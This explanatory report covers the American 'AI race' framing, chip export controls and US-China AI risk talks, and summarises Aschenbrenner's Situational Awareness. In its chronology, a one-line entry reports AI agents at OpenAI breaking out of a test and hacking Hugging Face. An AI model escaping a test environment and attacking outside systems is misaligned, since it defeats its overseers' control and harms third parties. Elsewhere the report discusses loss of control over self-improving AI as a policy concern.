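# "Winning the AI race" as United States strategy, and its view of risk talks with China

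## What does "winning the AI race" mean?

American officials, company heads and commentators often describe artificial intelligence (AI) development as a race between the United States and China. Both Joe Biden and Donald Trump made staying ahead an aim of federal policy, and since 2022 that aim has shaped what American companies may sell to China and how Washington deals with Beijing on AI's dangers. The idea of a race was already in use by 2018, when, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate that limits on facial recognition would make American firms fall behind Chinese ones. Defence companies soon made the same argument about military AI.

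On 14 September 2026, days after the heads of several AI companies had called for a slower pace, Trump wrote on social media: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He added, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread*, that the United States was leading China and everyone else, but he did not say in what. People use "winning" to mean at least four different things, and a country can lead in one while trailing in another.

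### Four prizes

Winning can mean reaching a threshold before anyone else. The threshold is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes as AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Sometimes it is superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. But since September 2026 the Trump administration has also used "super intelligence", or SI, for AI of every kind, because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) explains. So an "SI incident" in a White House document means any AI incident, not only one involving AI far beyond human ability.

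Arriving first matters so much because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. If a laboratory's models became good enough to do most of the work of designing their successors, each generation would do that work faster than the last, and a head start of a few months would grow until no rival could close it. The Los Angeles Times reported that leading American companies had begun to use their most advanced models to train new ones, and that people in the industry expect whichever company masters the process first to win in this sense. In the strongest version of the claim, the winner would gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower any rival or dictate terms to it.

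Critics dispute several of the many assumptions behind this argument. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that there is no single threshold and that competitors would copy AGI as they copy everything else, and notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* accepts that the United States might well reach AGI a year or two before China, but questions what it would do with that lead. The United States would gain very little if it stood by while China caught up. Getting there first would therefore create a permanent lead only with runaway improvement in AI or a government willing to use its temporary advantage against its rival. Advocates of racing to AGI should say which of these they are counting on.

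Others use "winning" to mean keeping a lead, with no finish line. In this sense, the United States is winning as long as it has the best frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology quoted by the Lowy Institute, rejects the idea of a race with a medal for first place and prefers to speak of winning "the AI future". Officials usually state the lead in months, and the figures vary considerably. AsiaOne's *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) collects several of them. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said in 2025 that China was three to six months behind in AI development. In 2026 the Commerce Department put one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier. Asia Society's analysts put the gap between the two countries' frontier models at roughly two to three months, down from earlier estimates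 of 12 to 14. These figures are not comparable enough to show a trend, because Sacks was giving a general judgement about a country and the Commerce Department was rating a single product.

Winning can also mean selling AI technology to most of the world. If most of the world's data centres run on American chips, and most of its software on American models, the United States earns the money and has a large say in the technology's standards, even when a Chinese laboratory has an equally good model. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) lists setting standards among the aims of those who promote the race idea, along with research breakthroughs and AGI. Protecting American supply chains is also part of this kind of winning. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according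 to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Some people in the industry think China is already ahead in the competition for users, at least for open-weight models, whose core files anyone can download and modify. Clement Delangue, head of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, said so in August 2026.

In the fourth and final meaning, the winner is the country that first turns AI into economic output and military strength. A country can invent a technology and still benefit less from it than another that adopts it sooner, so spending on data centres is a poor measure of who is winning. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese developers, planned to invest about $53 billion over three years. Brookings concedes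 that the United States would be well ahead if only computing power and AGI mattered. The Council on Foreign Relations contrasts the American bet on these with a Chinese plan to spread AI through industry by incentives and sanctions. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, which follows an article in *Foreign Affairs*, describes five races: to innovate, to bring AI into national security organisations, to bring it into the economy, to shape the world's AI technology, and a "race to the bottom". It says the United States may have a narrow lead in the sprint for AGI but is in a far more precarious position in the other four races.

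### One chip, two scorecards

These aims can conflict, and chip sales to China are the clearest example. Export controls are rules that ban the sale of certain goods abroad or require a licence to sell them. Since 2022 the United States has used them to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. In late 2025 Trump decided to let Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, sell China its H200, a powerful chip but not its best.

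Selling these chips to China increases American market share, because a Chinese buyer who pays an American supplier has less reason to pay a Chinese one. But it can also cut months from the American lead in models, because laboratories train and run their models on these chips, and a laboratory with more of them can catch up sooner. AsiaOne reported that critics in Washington who favour a harder line on China objected on this second ground. Both sides may be right about the direction of the effect, since they measure winning differently.

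The sale of H200s to China seems to have had little effect on either market share or the lead in models. Scott Bessent, Trump's Treasury secretary, said on 20 November 2026 that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own chips, which he guessed were many years behind (Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had acted against Chinese companies getting round the controls by renting advanced chips in data centres outside China. The administration was licensing one chip for the Chinese market while restricting access to better ones, which makes sense only if it cares about both market share and the lead in models. Asia Society's analysts doubt that withholding chips preserves a lead in models at all.

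### What risk talks can consist of

Risk talks are government-to-government talks between Washington and Beijing on the dangers of AI, whether or not they aim at an agreement. The term covers a friendly conversation and also, at the far end, inspectors in data centres. From least to most binding, the forms are these:

1. An exchange of views. Officials meet, describe what worries them and go home with no new duties. In September 2026 Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed on a standing dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue; the White House calls it the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue.

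2. An incident channel, a line by which each government tells the other of serious AI incidents. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have minutes to decide whether the other country had attacked. Trump and Xi agreed to set up such a channel at the same summit, but in mid-November it was not yet working, and communication still ran mostly through direct contact between senior officials, VOA reported. Much depends on the wording. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would sit at each end of the line.

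3. Shared testing practice. Each side explains how it checks an advanced model before release. Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected an exchange of this kind. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), wants the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a system, which would carry the talks from comparing notes towards a common minimum.

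4. A declared limit on use. Each government states what it will not do with AI, and the other takes its word. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. In Shenzhen in November 2026, by Bessent's account, Trump and Xi extended the principle to all major military operations. No written statement from the meeting contains the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Nor is it clear what would satisfy it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

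5. A verified limit on development. Both countries agree not to build certain systems, and each can check that the other complies without relying on its word. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that works on extinction risk from AI, has called for mutual monitoring to ensure that neither country pursues recursively self-improving machines, as the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* reported. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

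The two governments have tried or promised something on each of the first four rungs. Nothing on the fifth exists.

How much these measures would hinder the United States depends on which prize it is after. A verified ban on recursive self-improvement would block the main route by which people expect someone to reach superintelligence first. It would do much less to stop either country from selling chips or using existing models in factories. An incident channel would hardly affect the pursuit of any of the four prizes, unless its reports revealed something about the systems involved.

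A concession here means giving the other side something of value without an equal return. The thing of value may be technology, information, standing, time or a slower pace of development. A limit that holds back both countries equally is not a concession by either, but if only one country obeys it, that country has made a concession. This is why arguments about talks so often turn into arguments about verification.

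Linkage means making progress on one issue depend on another, for instance if Beijing agreed to discuss AI risk only in return for looser export controls. The September summit's list of outcomes included the AI dialogue alongside tariff cuts and two giant pandas for a zoo in Atlanta. This is not yet linkage, since any item could go ahead without the rest. But the setting makes linkage easy. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, places preparations for the next session inside the two countries' trade consultations, with Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng leading the AI dialogue. Bessent has kept the subjects apart, at least in public, saying that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition".

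### Why call it a doctrine?

*Race doctrine* is an analyst's label for the view that the United States must reach and keep first place in AI, ahead of China, and that other AI policy should serve this aim. It has no founding text. It is a set of premises shared by people with otherwise different politics, who disagree about what follows from them. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, observes that American leaders agree that the race matters for the balance of power but not on how to make the technology advance American values.

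Holders of the doctrine also disagree about talks with China. Trump's team was divided before the September summit over whether to negotiate at all, the Los Angeles Times reported, and senior officials doubted that anyone could verify or enforce an agreement. Bessent, who has run the talks, also wants American laboratories to keep their lead, and he sees no contradiction between the two. In May 2026 he doubted that the two governments would be talking about AI if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Other holders of the doctrine fear that the United States will lose its lead through talks.

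### Chronology, 2021 to December 2026

- March 2021: The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, urges the United States to win the technology competition with China.
- September 2022: Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies.
- October 2022: The Commerce Department restricts sales of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China.
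- November 2023: Biden and Xi, meeting in California, agree to hold government talks on AI.
- May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold those talks in Geneva.
- June 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, publishes *Situational Awareness*, an essay series on the race to superintelligence.
- October 2024: Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* for a coalition of democracies that leads in AI.
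- November 2024: Biden and Xi agree that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons.
- January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, a model that unsettles American assumptions about the lead.
- July 2025: Trump declares that America will win the AI race, and his administration publishes an action plan titled *Winning the Race*.
- December 2025: Trump allows sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China.
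- May 2026: Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to begin talks on AI safety.
- July 2026: AI agents at OpenAI break out of a test and hack the company Hugging Face.
- 14 September 2026: Trump posts "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"
- 25 September 2026: The White House announces the AI dialogue and the incident channel, CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports.
- 16 November 2026: The Commerce Department tightens rules on remote access to advanced chips.
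- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and, by Bessent's account, agree to keep humans in major military decisions.
- 27 November 2026: The date that UDN gives for the next session of the AI dialogue.
- December 2026: Trump and Xi plan their fourth meeting of the year, at the G20 summit in Miami.

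## How did the Biden administration combine a technology lead with AI talks?

The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips to widen the American lead, and sent officials to discuss the dangers of AI with their Chinese counterparts. It kept the two policies separate by declaring in advance that the talks could not loosen the restrictions. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) had already recommended versions of both policies in its final report of March 2021.

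### A commission that wanted to win and to talk

Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice chair. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they wrote that "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China". They considered China an equal in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications. In the report's chapter *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, the commissioners gave China a reasonable chance of becoming the leading centre of AI innovation within a decade. They wrote that China's progress in AI was a security concern only because the country had a single-party authoritarian regime that threatened American interests.

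Even so, the commission did not want to cut China off, because researchers, suppliers and investors in the two countries depended on each other and severing those ties could hurt Americans. It preferred "targeted disentanglement", separating the two countries only in the sectors that mattered most for security. It also proposed a regular, high-level dialogue with China on AI, biotechnology and other new technologies. Officials would use it to look for narrow areas of cooperation, such as disaster relief, and to raise concerns about particular uses of the technology.

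The commission was more guarded about military AI. It rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons in another chapter, NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. In an earlier draft, quoted in Information Age's *US urged to ignore AI weapons ban*, it predicted that Russian or Chinese commitments on such weapons "likely would be empty ones". Yet it urged Washington to seek public promises from Moscow and Beijing that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons, while conceding that nobody could verify such promises. It argued that a government confident that its rivals were not automating nuclear launches would have less reason to automate its own.

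This is consistent, even though a government that breaks one promise can break another, because being cheated would have harmed the United States far more in one case than in the other. The United States wanted autonomous weapons and would have lost something by giving them up while China built them. It already required the president to authorise any nuclear strike, so it would have given up nothing by saying so, even if China lied.

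The commission also wanted the United States to stay two generations ahead of China in semiconductor manufacturing, according to Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021). To that end, it proposed export controls on advanced chipmaking tools, partly to "slow the advancement of China's semiconductor industry", a phrase quoted in Asia Times' *China’s ambitions threatened by US equipment ban* (2021).

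### "As large of a lead as possible"

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, warned at the commission's summit in July 2021 that long-term American leadership in technology was "not assured" (White House, 2021). On 16 September 2022, he spoke at a conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies*).

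By then Sullivan thought a fixed lead was not enough. American policy had long followed what he called a "sliding scale", under which the country needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. Officials could let China buy older technology and raise the limit as American technology improved, so the gap stayed about the same. Sullivan said the strategic environment no longer allowed this, and that in certain foundational technologies the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". In this respect he went further than the commission, whose two-generation lead was the kind of relative advantage he was abandoning.

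Sullivan's line came in a passage on export controls, though people often quote it as if it covered technology in general. His examples were advanced logic chips, which do calculations, and advanced memory chips. He called these foundational because progress in computing contributes to progress in almost every other field, including weapons.

He also argued that export controls had proved to be more than a preventative tool. Western restrictions imposed after Russia invaded Ukraine had forced it to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment, he said. In his view, controls could therefore be "a new strategic asset" for harming adversaries and, over time, weakening their forces.

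Three weeks later, on 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department applied this thinking to China. Its rules restricted American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling China their high-end chips for AI and supercomputing (South China Morning Post, 2024). A chip needed a licence if it passed thresholds for both processing power and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. That speed mattered because laboratories train large models on thousands of chips working together. The department also restricted tools for making advanced chips and required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories produce them.

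In practice, the policy broke with the sliding scale by fixing the thresholds. Each time Nvidia released a faster generation of chips, American laboratories could buy it but Chinese ones could not, so the gap between the hardware each could legally buy would widen without any new decision in Washington.

### How the yard grew

The administration used the phrase "small yard, high fence" to describe strict controls on a short list of technologies and ordinary trade in everything else. Robert Gates, Barack Obama's defence secretary, had proposed the same idea in 2010, when he asked for higher walls around fewer items. Lorand Laskai and Samm Sacks used the phrase in *Foreign Affairs* in 2018, when they argued against broader restrictions on technology ties with China. Sullivan adopted it within days of the October 2022 rules and repeated it in an April 2023 speech on economic policy at Brookings,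 *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (Sullivan, 2023).

The controls soon expanded. Nvidia responded to the 2022 rules with the A800, a version of its A100 chip with slower connections, which it could sell to China because the chip fell below the threshold for connection speed. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped that threshold and relied on measures of processing power. The new rules covered the A800 and also the RTX 4090, a graphics card made for video games. To stop resale to China, the department also began to require licences for advanced chips going to more than 40 other countries. According to *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis*, the update was meant to reduce circumvention and to keep China from buying or making the leading-edge chips it needed for military advantage. The Netherlands, home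 to the leading maker of lithography machines, had introduced its own controls on chipmaking tools a month earlier.

In December 2024, the department extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, and to two dozen more types of chipmaking tools. It also added 140 companies to its list of restricted buyers.

The largest extension was the AI diffusion rule, issued in January 2025, a week before Biden left office. It divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips more or less freely, China and other countries under American arms embargoes could not buy them, and everyone else, including India, Israel and Poland, faced limits on how many they could import. The rule also restricted, for the first time, exports of the most powerful closed models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. The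 Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

Each step was a reasonable attempt to fix a weakness in the one before. A chip control fails if the manufacturer can redesign the chip, if a middleman in another country can buy it, or if China can make its own. But closing each gap meant controlling more products and more countries. In April 2023 Sullivan said the measures concerned "a small number of countries" and were not aimed at emerging economies, but by January 2025 the administration was rationing chips to most of the world.

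### Were the controls narrow?

In April 2023, Sullivan said the controls covered "a narrow slice of technology" that could tilt the military balance, and he rejected Beijing's description of them as a "technology blockade". He said the aim was to keep American and allied technology from being used against the countries that made it, while leaving other trade alone. He noted that trade between the United States and China had set a record the year before.

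Critics answered that the aim was to hold China back. They had a good deal of evidence, much of it from American officials. Keeping American chips out of enemy missiles does not require the largest possible lead in every kind of advanced chip. The commission had openly recommended slowing China's chip industry. Advanced AI chips also have far more civilian uses than military ones, so denying them to all of China to keep them from its army restrains Chinese hospitals and car makers as well.

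Both descriptions can be true. For most of Biden's term, the list of controlled goods was short compared with everything the two countries traded, but the controls could still have a broad effect because so much else depends on advanced chips. Sullivan himself had argued that chips were the foundation of a modern economy, so he could not easily claim that restricting them barely affected China's economy.

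Other critics shared the goal of keeping a technology lead but doubted that export controls would achieve it. Reinsch (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, argued that controls on chipmaking tools pushed China to develop its own and to buy from suppliers in third countries, which would eventually weaken American technological leadership. The early evidence on the lead was mixed. In August 2024, ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024) put SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer, about five years behind Taiwan's TSMC. In the same report, Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights said that Chinese companies were two generations behind, the same gap as ten years earlier.

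Less than two years into the controls, the United States and its partners had roughly the lead in manufacturing that the commission had asked for, but there was no sign yet of the ever larger lead that Sullivan wanted. This does not prove that the controls failed, because China was spending heavily to catch up and might have narrowed the gap without them.

### From Woodside to Geneva

The administration had argued from early on that it could compete with China and hold talks at the same time. In the same April 2023 speech, Sullivan said that managing competition responsibly took two willing parties and the "strategic maturity" to keep lines of communication open while competing. In this view, talks were meant to keep the competition from ending in an accident or a war, without limiting how hard either country competed.

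Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023, four weeks after the Commerce Department tightened its chip export rules. They agreed that government experts should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI, alongside work on military communications and the drug trade. AI was included partly because of unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts, known as Track 2 dialogues. A speaker quoted by DefenseScoop (2024) thought AI probably would not have been among the summit's seven results without these dialogues, because the subject was too complicated for officials to take up unprepared.

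Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi agreed in Beijing in April 2024 to hold a first meeting on AI risks, according to Martina and Hunnicutt in *UPDATE 1-US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. Before the meeting, American officials tried to lower expectations, telling reporters that they sought no joint statement, technical collaboration or cooperation on frontier research. "Our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation," one said in Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss ‘AI Risk’*. The officials were ruling out things that China might have wanted, such as relief from technology controls or a closer look at American research.

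The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May. Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side, which also included the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. He brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry.

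The next day each government gave its own account:

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "candid and constructive" | in-depth, professional and constructive |
| Main message | AI must be safe, secure and trustworthy if countries are to enjoy its benefits | AI should be centred on people and used for good |
| Who should set the rules | A global consensus, which the United States would keep building | The United Nations, in the leading role |
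| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and pressure" in AI |
| What comes next | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the two leaders agreed in San Francisco |

The American column follows the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), and the Chinese column the Foreign Ministry's account as translated by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The White House left out China's protest about restrictions, and the Foreign Ministry left out the American charge of misuse. Keaten and Chan noted in the Associated Press report *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (2024) that Watson did not explain what misuse she meant. They added that a leading role for the United Nations could sideline the United States, so the dispute over who should write the rules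 was also partly about the race.

### Why was there no second round?

In Beijing in late August 2024, Sullivan and Wang agreed to hold another round of the AI dialogue "at an appropriate time", Xinhua (2024) reported. When Sullivan met Xi on 29 August, they discussed the commitments made at Woodside, including those on AI safety and risk, according to The American Presidency Project's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*. No second round took place before Biden left office, and neither government is known to have explained why.

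One explanation is that the two countries sent different kinds of delegates. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, say that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, which led the discussion into politics and trade. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, which welcomes talks but warns against binding agreements, also criticizes Beijing's choice of diplomats. The participant lists only partly support this explanation. A diplomat led the Chinese delegation, but it also included agencies with technical responsibilities, and the Americans in charge were policy officials from the White House and the State Department.

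The export controls are at least as plausible a reason. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, predicted a week after Geneva that the controls would remain a "sore point" in any further AI talks. Reuters had just reported that Washington was considering controls on AI models as well as chips, so the Chinese delegates had reason to expect more restrictions while they discussed safety. A Geopolitechs commentary suggested that Beijing might be tying AI governance to its wider grievance over American pressure on its AI industry. If so, Beijing was making the kind of link that the administration had tried to rule out.

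But the American election could also explain the delay. It was ten weeks away when Sullivan and Wang agreed on a second round, and Beijing had little reason to start a long technical exchange with officials who might soon leave office. It is not yet publicly known which of these reasons mattered most.

### The October memorandum and the Lima statement

On 24 October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI with three aims: to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI, to use AI for national security, and to build international rules for it. The first aim included safety because the administration reasoned that the military and intelligence agencies would adopt AI faster if they could rely on it. The memorandum made the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute the main contact for companies that volunteered their frontier models for government testing. It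 also ordered the intelligence agencies to give high priority to foreign threats against the American AI industry.

Talks with China were a small part of this plan. Biden told the State Department to draw up a strategy for international AI rules, mainly with allies and partners, and to include guidance on engaging with competitors. A framework issued with the memorandum forbade agencies to use AI in ways that would remove humans from decisions on nuclear weapons. The Pentagon had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" in its nuclear policy review of October 2022, as the commission had recommended the year before.

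Biden and Xi held their last meeting in Lima on 16 November, three weeks after the memorandum. They affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments made this public. The State Department had been pressing China and Russia for such a declaration since before the Geneva talks, and the commission had asked for one in 2021.

MacCarthy and Schonander argue that this was not a formal agreement, because neither government's restraint depended on the other's. Each already favored the policy for its own reasons, and they had to negotiate only when and where to announce it. This fits the American record, since Washington had adopted the policy two years earlier. That independence also made the statement possible without verification. The United States accepted no new limits, and China publicly stated a position that it had not previously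 been willing to state jointly.

### How far did the separation hold?

The Biden administration kept its export controls almost completely separate from its AI talks with China. It relaxed no chip control in return for talks, and it tightened the rules a month before the Woodside summit and again sixteen days after the Lima meeting. These years offer no evidence for the fear that a dialogue on risk would lead to softer export controls.

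But Beijing never accepted that the subjects were separate, and the choice of American delegates made it harder to pretend that they were. Chhabra, who led the American team in Geneva, had explained the administration's strategy for technology competition at an event recorded by Brookings (2022), a week before the October 2022 chip rules. His team also included officials from the Commerce Department, which writes and enforces the controls, so Chinese delegates who wanted to protest about chips could do so directly to the officials responsible.

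The Lima statement shows that China would agree to a statement on AI risk while the controls were in force and even growing. But this one was easy to accept because it required no observable change in behaviour. A harder test would have been asking Beijing to give up some secrecy or speed, for example by showing American officials how Chinese laboratories check a dangerous model before release. With only one round of talks, the administration never got far enough to ask for that.

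## What did the AGI manifestos argue about China?

Jake Sullivan wanted a large lead over China because advanced chips help with almost everything, including weapons. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher on OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, gave a more drastic reason. His essay series *Situational Awareness* argues that superintelligence could arrive by 2030 and that the first country to build it could disarm every rival, including nuclear powers. Lawfare noted that he was raising millions of dollars at the time for an investment fund based on the same thesis.

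### From GPT-4 to a decisive advantage

The argument starts with a forecast in the opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, where Aschenbrenner calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expects such models to do the work of an AI researcher. He extrapolates from the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4. The computing power used to train leading models had been growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms were making each unit of it about three times as effective each year. Together these make roughly a tenfold gain each year, or 10,000-fold in four years. Aschenbrenner expects about 100,000-fold, which requires companies to expand their training computers faster than the long-run trend.

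In the next chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, the models take over AI research. When Aschenbrenner was writing, a leading laboratory employed a few hundred researchers. With the chips he expected by 2027, it could run the equivalent of 100 million, so research effort would grow about a million times. He assumes that this would make algorithmic progress only ten times faster, fitting a decade of it into a year, because experiments also need computers, which would still be scarce.

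Aschenbrenner discusses the weak points of this step at length. If AI could do most of a researcher's job but not all of it, people would have to do the rest, which he thinks would delay progress by a couple of years. The objection he finds most compelling came from a friend, James Bradbury, who pointed out that tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning but contribute little to progress at the leading laboratories. Perhaps extra researchers are of little use without extra computers. Aschenbrenner replies that automated researchers would pick better experiments and make fewer mistakes, and so get at least ten times as much out of the same machines. Nobody could test that in 2024. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* later argued that laboratories would soon be able to run far more automated researchers than they have employees,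 which supports his estimate of their number but doesn't resolve Bradbury's objection.

Aschenbrenner makes the military part of his argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter about China. His example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground campaign, losing 31 tanks to Iraq's more than 3,000. He argues that a lead of one to three years in AI could produce the same mismatch if superintelligence speeds up weapons research enough. He thinks such a lead would defeat even nuclear deterrence, because better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every remaining missile.

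### Theft, and a government project

Aschenbrenner did not think China was racing for AGI in 2024, but he wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Communist Party recognized its importance. He argued that China could then steal American AI technology and build infrastructure faster than the United States. In a decade, China had added about as much electricity capacity as the whole American grid has.

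*Lock Down the Labs* warns about the theft of model weights and algorithmic secrets. A thief can copy weights like any other file. If China stole the weights of an automated researcher just before AI research began to accelerate, it could start its own acceleration and the American lead would vanish. Aschenbrenner considered the theft of algorithmic secrets the more urgent problem. He thought these secrets could soon be worth as much as having a computing cluster ten to a hundred times larger, whereas export controls raised Chinese laboratories' computing costs perhaps threefold. On these numbers, lax security at the laboratories could cancel the effect of the October 2022 chip rules several times over. The research organisation RAND considers algorithmic insights harder to protect than weights, because they are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's memories.

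Aschenbrenner doubts that private companies could keep out Chinese intelligence, even with a crash security programme, so in *The Project* he predicts that the government will take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site, and allied democracies to pool their resources, as Britain and the United States did to build the atomic bomb. He presents this mainly as a forecast, though he also thinks it is the only sane option.

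Finally, Aschenbrenner worries about losing control of superhuman systems, and he expects that someone may need to delay for six months in the middle of the acceleration to check that they are safe. A country can delay that long without losing its lead only if its rival is more than six months behind. The United States could "cash in" part of a two-year lead for this purpose, and Aschenbrenner wants it to be willing to do so, but with a two-month lead it would probably press on and hope the systems were safe.

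### When would he offer China a deal?

Aschenbrenner does want a deal with China, but only once the United States has all but won.

He calls an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that a government that understood AGI well enough to fear it would also understand that falling a few months behind could be permanent, so it would be tempted to cheat and would expect the other government to cheat too. He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a secret crash programme would have gained little. A world with no warheads would be much less stable, because the first country to rebuild a few would dominate the rest. He thinks an AI treaty would resemble that world, at least in the early phase around superintelligence.

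Aschenbrenner wants the United States to make China an offer "if and when it becomes clear that the US will decisively win". China would receive a share of superintelligence's peaceful benefits and a guarantee that the United States would not interfere in its affairs. In return, it would accept safety rules and a nonproliferation regime. Aschenbrenner expects Beijing to agree because it would know that it had lost. He also wants the offer to prevent a last attempt to sabotage the American effort. *The Project* proposes a similar offer to a wider group of countries, including dictatorships, which would have to give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on technology with military uses.

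The timing of Aschenbrenner's proposed deal creates a serious problem. He rejects an early treaty because a country close to a decisive advantage would be tempted to break its word, but his later deal depends on the United States keeping its word in that same position. Once the United States could easily disarm China, it is unclear what would hold it to its guarantee. He would also make the offer when an American victory looked likely but was not yet complete, which is when China would have the most reason to attack American data centres.

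He cites the nuclear nonproliferation regime as his precedent and attributes it to American leadership backed by military power. But the United States negotiated the 1968 nonproliferation treaty with a Soviet Union that had a large nuclear arsenal. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused.

This argument applies to agreements that limit development, not to every kind of risk talks. An incident channel doesn't require either country to slow down, so neither could gain a decisive advantage by cheating on it.

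### How have the forecasts fared?

Aschenbrenner's conclusion depends on several forecasts all coming true. If AGI by 2027, a rapid acceleration, a decisive military advantage and a competitive China each had a 70 per cent chance, given the steps before, the chance of all four would be about one in four. That would be alarming enough to prepare for, but a sensible policy would also have to work if any of the forecasts proved wrong.

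He put dates on many of his forecasts, and some of those dates have passed. His forecasts about AI's abilities have held up best. In June 2024 the best model correctly answered about 60 per cent of the doctoral-level science questions in a test called GPQA, while experts in the relevant fields scored about 80 per cent. He expected the next generation or two of models to master the test. That December, OpenAI reported a score of about 88 per cent for its o3 model. Leading American companies have since begun to use their best models to train new ones, but people still direct the research, so his forecast of a fully automated researcher by the end of 2027 remains open.

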